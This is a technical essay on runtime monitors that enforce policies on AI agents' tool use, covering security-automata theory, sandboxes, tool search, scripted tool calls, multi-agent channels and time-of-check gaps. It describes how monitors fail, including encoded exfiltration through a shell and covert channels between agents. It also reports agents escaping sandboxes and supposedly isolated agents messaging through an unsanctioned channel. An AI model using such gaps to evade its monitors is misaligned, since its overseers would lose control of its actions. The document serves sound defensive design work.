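Some policies can't be enforced by stopping the agent, however good the monitor is. Schneider worked out the limits for monitors that observe a program's steps and halt it before it breaks a policy. He represented such a monitor as a security automaton, a simple machine that changes state as the program acts. His example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file:

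| State | The program reads a file | The program sends a message | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| No file read yet | Move to "file read" | Allow | Allow |
| File read | Allow | Stop the program | Allow |

Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties. A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens, and a violation must be recognisable from what the program has done so far, whatever it does next. "Never send a message after reading a file" is a safety property.

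A monitor that has access to only one run can't check exactly whether an agent obeys the rule "never reveal a secret". Whether an email reveals a salary depends on whether the email would have been different if the salary had been different, and a single run doesn't show that. In practice, the monitor enforces a stricter rule that prevents the leak but also blocks some harmless messages, such as a lunch confirmation sent after the agent has read a payroll file.

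Stopping a program also can't make it take a required action. Schneider gives the example of a seller who has taken a customer's money. The monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except deliver the service, but it can't force the delivery. It can't enforce real-time deadlines either. If somebody must get access to a resource within ten seconds, that time keeps running after the monitor halts the program.

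Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, studied monitors that can also change what a program does. They distinguish four kinds:

- a truncation automaton can only stop the program;
- a suppression automaton can also drop individual actions and let the program continue;
- an insertion automaton can stop the program or add actions of its own;
- an edit automaton can do all of these.

A monitor should produce only behaviour that satisfies the policy, and should preserve the meaning of any run that already satisfies it. If a program can attempt any actions in any order, and the monitor has to pass on each valid action before it processes the next, then a monitor that can drop or add actions enforces exactly the safety properties, the same as one that can only stop the program. Dropping and adding actions becomes useful when the monitor has some information about how runs will continue,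 or when two different sequences of actions have the same effect.

Ligatti and colleagues consider programs that acquire a resource, use it up to twice and then release it. A new policy allows only one use but still requires the release. If the monitor stops a program at the second use, the resource is never released. A suppression automaton can skip the second use and let the program continue to the release. An insertion automaton can insert the release and then stop the program.

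In another example, a policy requires an authenticated login, but a program first attempts an unauthenticated one. The monitor can't allow the attempt, because the authenticated login might never follow, and it shouldn't stop the program either, because that login might come next. A suppression automaton drops the attempt and lets the program continue. If the program then makes the authenticated login, the result is the same as if it had never made the first attempt.

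Suppose an agent gives a contractor temporary access to a folder, and the policy requires the agent to withdraw the access before the session ends. If the monitor stops the agent before then for some other reason, the contractor keeps the access. The monitor therefore needs to withdraw the access itself before it stops the agent, which requires the right to change the folder's permissions. Ligatti and colleagues warn that a monitor may lack the passwords or keys for an action it has to add. An organisation should check that its monitor can withdraw access before it lets an agent grant temporary access.

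The monitor also can't delay every action until it is clear whether the action is safe. Ligatti and colleagues note that a delay can change how an interactive program behaves, because the program may need the result of one action before it can continue. An agent that needs the result of a database query, for example, can't continue until the query runs. An email is easier to delay, because the agent usually needs only a confirmation. The monitor can put the message in an outbox, tell the agent that the message is waiting there, and release or delete it later.

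### Choosing a resolution

| Conflict | What to try first | If that isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool would complete a forbidden set, and the agent has read nothing yet | Refuse the tool, or turn off one that the task doesn't need | Divide the task between sessions |
| Private data is in the context, and the agent wants to write to an outsider | Narrow the message or its recipients | Turn off every outbound tool |
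| Untrusted text is in the context, and the agent requests a powerful tool | Refuse the call | Start a fresh session without the text |
| The task needs A, B and C together | Ask a person to approve each exact action | Let the agent prepare a draft and have a person carry out the action |
| The agent treats an assessment as an authorisation | Refuse the call and ask whoever has the authority to decide | Turn off the tool until that person answers |
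| An approval names a different action or recipient | Refuse the call and request a new approval | Limit the tool to the approved recipient |
| Two permitted tools make contradictory changes | Apply a priority rule and log the discarded value | Ask the owner of the record |
| Two goals compete for time, money or another quantity | Relax both within set limits | Give priority to the more critical goal |
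| One rule permits an action and another forbids it | Apply the prohibition | Have the policy's owner write a narrow exception into it |
| The agent has granted temporary access that must end | Insert the withdrawal before the session closes | Alert somebody who can withdraw it |
| The agent repeatedly tries to send private data to an unknown address | Revoke the session and its access keys | Stop anything the agent left running and reverse its changes |

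## Where the checks fail when agents compose tools as they go

A monitor can resolve only the conflicts it detects. Detecting them is easiest when an agent has a few fixed tools that each do one thing, but many agents now run shell commands, search for new tools mid-task, write scripts that call several tools, and pass work to other agents.

### Tools that can do almost anything

A shell lets an agent run any command on a computer, so with this one tool it can list a folder, read a stored password or upload a file to a website. A browser can open strangers' pages, display the owner's private accounts and submit forms. A code interpreter runs programs the agent writes, which can do whatever their environment permits.

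A tool like a shell is hard to label. If the monitor records everything a shell can do, the shell has all three of Meta's properties, and the monitor has to refuse it even to an agent with no other tools. *ToolGuardian*'s policy rejected a harmless terminal controller for much the same reason. If the monitor instead records the shell as a tool for running software tests, the agent can work, but the label is false because the agent can still use the shell to upload files. Inspecting each command doesn't help much, since an agent can write a program, save it as "report.py" and run it with a command that looks harmless.

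A sandbox can make a narrow label true by limiting what the shell can reach:

| What the shell can reach | What the monitor can truthfully record |
|---|---|
| The owner's whole account and the open internet | Reads private data, takes in strangers' text, changes files and sends data anywhere |
| One project folder and the open internet | Reads and changes the project, takes in strangers' text and sends the project's data anywhere |
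| One project folder and a public package registry | Reads and changes the project, takes in strangers' code and may be able to publish data on the registry |
| One project folder and no network | Reads and changes the project |

A monitor can safely combine the tool in the last row with many others, as long as the folder contains no secrets and no other tool sends the shell's output elsewhere.

*Inside the lethal trifecta*, McKerchar's article for the security company Sophos, describes several weaknesses of sandboxes. Most harnesses include a sandbox but leave it off by default, as Anthropic does in its coding agent, Claude Code. Agents have also escaped from sandboxes, sometimes because they couldn't finish a task inside. And a sandbox doesn't prevent an agent from misusing access that its job requires. For example, an agent with a password and an internet connection can still leak the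 password.

For the most sensitive systems, McKerchar recommends replacing general access with sealed tools. A separate program holds the password, makes one fixed kind of request to an approved address and returns only the result. The agent chooses the tool and its arguments but can't change the address. Each sealed tool does one thing, so the monitor can label it accurately. But the agent can no longer improvise, and somebody has to define a tool for every task. McKerchar found no single project that provides the whole arrangement. Strict limits on outgoing connections also restrict what an agent can do, because it can't research a topic on the web using only a short list of approved sites.

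### Tools the agent finds during a task

Loading every tool's definition at the start of a session fills up the context. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Tool search tool* estimates that a typical set of five servers, including GitHub and Slack, uses about 55,000 tokens before the agent does any work. With tool search, the agent starts with a few tools, searches a catalogue of up to 10,000 others and typically loads three to five.

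A check at the start of the session is of little use when an agent loads tools as it goes. A large catalogue will almost always contain some way to read private mail, open strangers' web pages and send messages, so checking the whole catalogue would lead a monitor to reject nearly every session. The monitor has to check each tool when the agent loads it.

How early the monitor can act depends on who runs the tool search. If Anthropic runs it, the developer still has to send every tool's definition with each request, so the monitor can prepare its records in advance. The response lists the tools that the search found, but it can also contain the agent's first call to one of them. In that case the monitor is too late to prevent the tool's activation, though it can still refuse the call if the developer's own software runs the tool. OpenAI's hosted search works in much the same way.

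If the developer's software runs the search, the monitor can act earlier by leaving out of the results any tool that would complete a forbidden set. According to OpenAI's *Tool search*, this software can also return tools that were not in the original request. OpenAI advises developers to validate the definitions of these tools carefully and expose only trusted ones. The monitor has no record for a tool nobody has reviewed, so it should assume the tool has the riskiest capabilities or refuse to load it.

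Some tools load only in groups. When an agent discovers Anthropic's browser toolset, every action the developer has enabled becomes available at once. A developer who wants an agent to read pages without submitting forms must therefore disable the other actions beforehand.

Broad approvals can defeat these checks. An example in Anthropic's documentation for its agent software turns on tool search and uses a wildcard to approve every tool on a remote server in advance. This is convenient, but it also approves tools the developer may never have examined. McKerchar advises companies not to let agents install tools and plugins by themselves. An agent can propose a new tool, and a person reviews the proposal before the tool becomes available. The review may take hours.

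### Scripts that call several tools

OpenAI and Anthropic both let a model write a short program that calls tools. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* gives the example of checking 20 employees' spending against their budgets. The program makes the calls and gives the model only the employees who exceeded their limits. The model would otherwise need 20 rounds of calls and have to read thousands of expense items.

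The monitor can still see the individual calls, as Anthropic's process shows:

1. The model writes a Python program, and the response to the developer includes its code.
2. Anthropic runs the program in an isolated container.
3. When the program calls one of the developer's tools, it pauses. The developer's software receives the call, its arguments and an identifier for the program.
4. The software runs the tool and returns the result to the program, which continues.
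5. The model receives only the program's final output.

The monitor can refuse a call at step 3. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes a similar process in JavaScript. The program has no direct network access, so it can reach outside systems only through tools the developer has enabled. It also can't search for new tools while it runs, so the active set stays the same throughout.

But data can now pass from one tool to another without entering the model's context. Suppose a program queries a payroll database, encodes the salaries and passes them to a messaging tool. A monitor that labels only the context would still label the session public when the message goes out. To prevent this, the monitor can give each program its own label, tighten it with every result the program receives, and check it before each outbound call. The identifier in step 3 makes this possible. When the program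 ends and its output enters the model's context, the monitor should apply the program's label there too.

This is safe but often too strict. The list of employees who overspent would carry the restrictions of every expense item the program read. Since the monitor has the code, it could instead try to work out which data reaches the output, but this is difficult for complicated programs.

Programs also have a security advantage, because an instruction hidden in a tool's result can't influence the model if the program never passes that text to the model. FIDES similarly keeps untrusted text in variables.

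Asking a person for approval is harder when a program is waiting for the answer. In Anthropic's system, the program's call times out after about four minutes, and the model typically tries again. If the owner then approves both requests, a recipient may get the same email twice. OpenAI recommends that models call tools directly to make changes or take actions that need approval. Both companies let developers specify whether a program may call a given tool, but Anthropic describes its setting as guidance for the model, so a monitor should also check where each call came from.

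The monitor can detect much less when an agent uses an ordinary shell. A script can read a file, encode it and upload it within a single command, without calling any of the developer's tools. Once the command has started, only the sandbox and the network limits can stop the upload.

### Combinations spread over agents and sessions

Suppose a company splits Email-Bot into two agents. One can read the owner's mail, which gives it properties A (untrusted input) and B (private data). The other can only send mail, which is property C. Both agents satisfy the Rule of Two. But if the first saves notes in a shared folder and the second reads them, the instruction in the spam and the private mail can both reach the agent that sends, even though neither agent's active set ever contains all three properties.

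A and B spread with the text, while C stays with the agent that has the outbound tool. When one agent is about to read what another wrote, a monitor can therefore update the reader's record like this:

reader's new record = reader's old record ∪ (writer's record ∩ {A, B})

In the example, the second agent's record becomes {C} ∪ {A, B} = {A, B, C}, so the monitor can stop it from opening the notes. The same rule works for sub-agents that report to a main agent. It also works for an agent that reads its own notes in a later session, as long as the monitor stores the writer's record with the notes.

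McKerchar ranks injections by how far they can spread. The mildest kind disappears when the session ends. If the agent saves the injected text to its memory, the text returns in every session that loads that memory. The text can also reach another agent through a message. If it enters a shared database, it can reach any agent that reads the database, possibly in systems the company doesn't control. McKerchar recommends logging every write to an agent's memory as a security event and inspecting what agents send each other.

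These measures work only on channels the monitor tracks. Two agents can communicate through anything that one can write and the other can read, such as a file name or the title of a calendar entry. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages through an unsanctioned channel. A company can close many such channels by giving each agent its own sandbox and sending all communication through the monitor. But the more information the agents exchange, the faster label creep will restrict them all.

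### Meaning that labels don't follow

Suppose an agent reads an employee's medical report and then writes, "He won't be able to travel before spring." The sentence reveals something private without using any words from the report. A monitor that labels the whole context will still catch it, but a more precise monitor can miss it by wrongly treating the sentence as independent of the report. It therefore makes sense to label the whole context for the most sensitive data and to use more precise methods only where a leak would do little damage.

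*CoSA* distinguishes two ways in which a later step can depend on an earlier one. In an artifact dependency, the earlier step supplies content or arguments. In a decision dependency, an assessment becomes a reason to act, or affects how the agent acts. Labels for confidentiality and trust suit artifact dependencies much better than decision dependencies. In the case where an agent moved a candidate to the final interview stage, the recommendation could have been accurate, come from a trusted skill and contained only data that belonged in the recruiting system. The monitor would then have found no violation in the labels, because they don't record whether anybody authorised the change.

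Another example in *CoSA* involves three skills. One checks the status of a software deployment, one collects material for reproducing a failure, and one runs validation steps. The agent uses them together and runs code from a submitted package without authorisation.

The monitor can prevent such mistakes by keeping approvals outside the model's context, in a record that only authorised people and systems can change. The model then can't authorise a call by writing that somebody has approved it. CoSA-Guard's authorisation check uses trusted records in a similar way, but such records don't help the monitor track information.

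### Conflicts nobody has written down

A rule against sending database records to GitHub won't detect two tools that keep overwriting a customer's address. *ToolGuardian* has seven templates for multi-step workflows, such as retrieving sensitive data and then making an external request, but none for two permitted tools that conflict. *ToolGuardian* acknowledges that its rules are not proof of a complete policy and recommends mutation tests, in which a tester deliberately changes a rule to see whether the existing tests detect the change.

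Doshi and colleagues propose a way to find missing rules before anything goes wrong. They adapt System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that engineers use in aviation and other high-risk fields. For the calendar agent, it works like this:

1. List the people whom the agent affects, here the user and the other people in the meeting.
2. Identify what they value. The user values privacy, and the others want to hear about changes in time.
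3. Turn each value into a possible loss, such as a leaked secret or a late notice.
4. Find behaviour that could cause the loss, such as including private details in an email.
5. Decide which losses matter enough to prevent, and write rules against them.

The method produced a rule that the agent must email every attendee directly after it changes an event. A security team concerned only with leaks might have overlooked this rule. When Doshi and colleagues modelled the agent without any rules, their software quickly found a sequence of steps that leaked private data. With the rules and the required confirmations in place, it found none within the length it searched.

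The analysis can still miss a loss that nobody thinks of. Doshi and colleagues also limit the analysis to agents with a specific task, because it is hard to state precise requirements for an agent that might do anything. A monitor for a general-purpose agent can refuse every action that no rule permits. This blocks unforeseen actions, including useful ones, but it won't catch an unforeseen conflict between two permitted actions.

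### Changes between the check and the action

Suppose Email-Bot is about to send a file to a mailing list. The monitor confirms that everybody on the list works for the company and allows the call. Before the message goes out, an employee adds an outside consultant to the list. The monitor's check was correct at the time, but the file still leaves the company. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap.

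Lilienthal and Hong (*Mind the Gap*, 2025) created 66 tasks to study the gap between a check and the action that follows it in agents. They tried rewriting the prompt, monitoring whether the relevant state had changed, and fusing tools so that the check and the action happen together. Together, the three measures reduced the rate of these vulnerabilities in the steps that agents carried out from 12% to 8%.

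Browser agents also face a much shorter gap, between choosing a button and clicking it. If the page changes in that time, the click may do something else. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) examines this problem within a single step of the agent's loop. According to the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), researchers found the gap to be common and exploitable in a study of ten open-source browser agents and many real websites.

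The best protection is to make the action depend on exactly what the monitor checked:

- For a file, the monitor can keep a fingerprint of the contents and send only a copy that matches.
- For a mailing list, it can replace the list with the individual addresses it has checked.
- For a database record, the agent can include the version number it read, and the database can reject the update if the record has changed since.
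- For a web page, the harness can compare the button with the original just before it clicks. This shortens the gap but doesn't close it, because the website can still change the page.

Human approval can lengthen the gap between the check and the action, since the owner may take an hour to answer. The monitor should therefore repeat its checks after the approval and before the action.

### What a monitor can't predict

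Some limits would remain even with perfect labels and a complete set of rules. In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman studied whether a computer can determine in advance if somebody could ever gain a particular right. They represented permissions as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might access, and a list of rights in each cell. Commands change the table, as in this simplified example:

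```
command share(giver, receiver, folder)
    if giver has "own" on folder
    then add "read" for receiver on folder
```

Commands can add or remove rights and create or destroy rows and columns. A right leaks if some sequence of commands includes a step that adds it to a cell where it was missing. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that whether a right can leak is undecidable in general, which means that no program can answer correctly for every set of commands and starting table.

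Their proof uses the table to simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that can carry out any computation. Each new row and column adds a square to the machine's tape, and the right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. A program that could detect every possible leak could therefore also determine whether any computation will finish, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

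The question is decidable for some restricted systems:

- Each command makes only one change to the table.
- No command can create new rows or columns. The table then has a limited number of possible states, although checking them could take an impractically long time.
- Commands never remove or destroy anything, and each tests for at most one right. Harrison and Ruzzo added this case in 1978.

Despite this result, a monitor can still check one step at a time without predicting the rest of the session. It can use the current table and the requested command to calculate the next table, and refuse the command if a forbidden right would appear. Some agents can also still be analysed. Spera's closure, for example, takes little time to compute because it uses a fixed list of capabilities and rules, and the agent can only gain capabilities.

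The result does rule out a program that could examine any agent's permissions in advance and always tell whether a right might leak. This matters most for agents that can create tools, accounts or other agents and give them permissions. A company can make the problem manageable by requiring a person to approve each addition. The set of tools, accounts and agents then stays fixed between approvals, so the monitor can analyse it afresh after each change.

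The 1976 result also covers only access rights, not the flow of information. If an agent that may read a payroll file copies it into a folder that is already public, everybody can read the salaries even though nobody has gained a right to the original file. Even if a monitor could predict every leak of a right, it would still have to track the data to catch this kind of disclosure.

### Long sessions and adaptive attackers

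An attacker who can try repeatedly may find one of these gaps. Adaptive attacks defeated most of the prompt-injection defences that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested, but the 2026 tests provide little evidence on whether such attacks would also defeat monitors that look for unsafe combinations.

*CoSA* leaves longer and more complex chains of skills to future work. *ToolGuardian* used only short workflows and warns that in longer ones, risk can build up through repeated changes to the data, delayed effects and intermediate files. The stress tests for NEXUS used a fixed set of plans that did not adapt to the monitor's refusals. No 2026 test seems to have pitted an adaptive attacker against a monitor for unsafe tool combinations over a long chain of tool calls.
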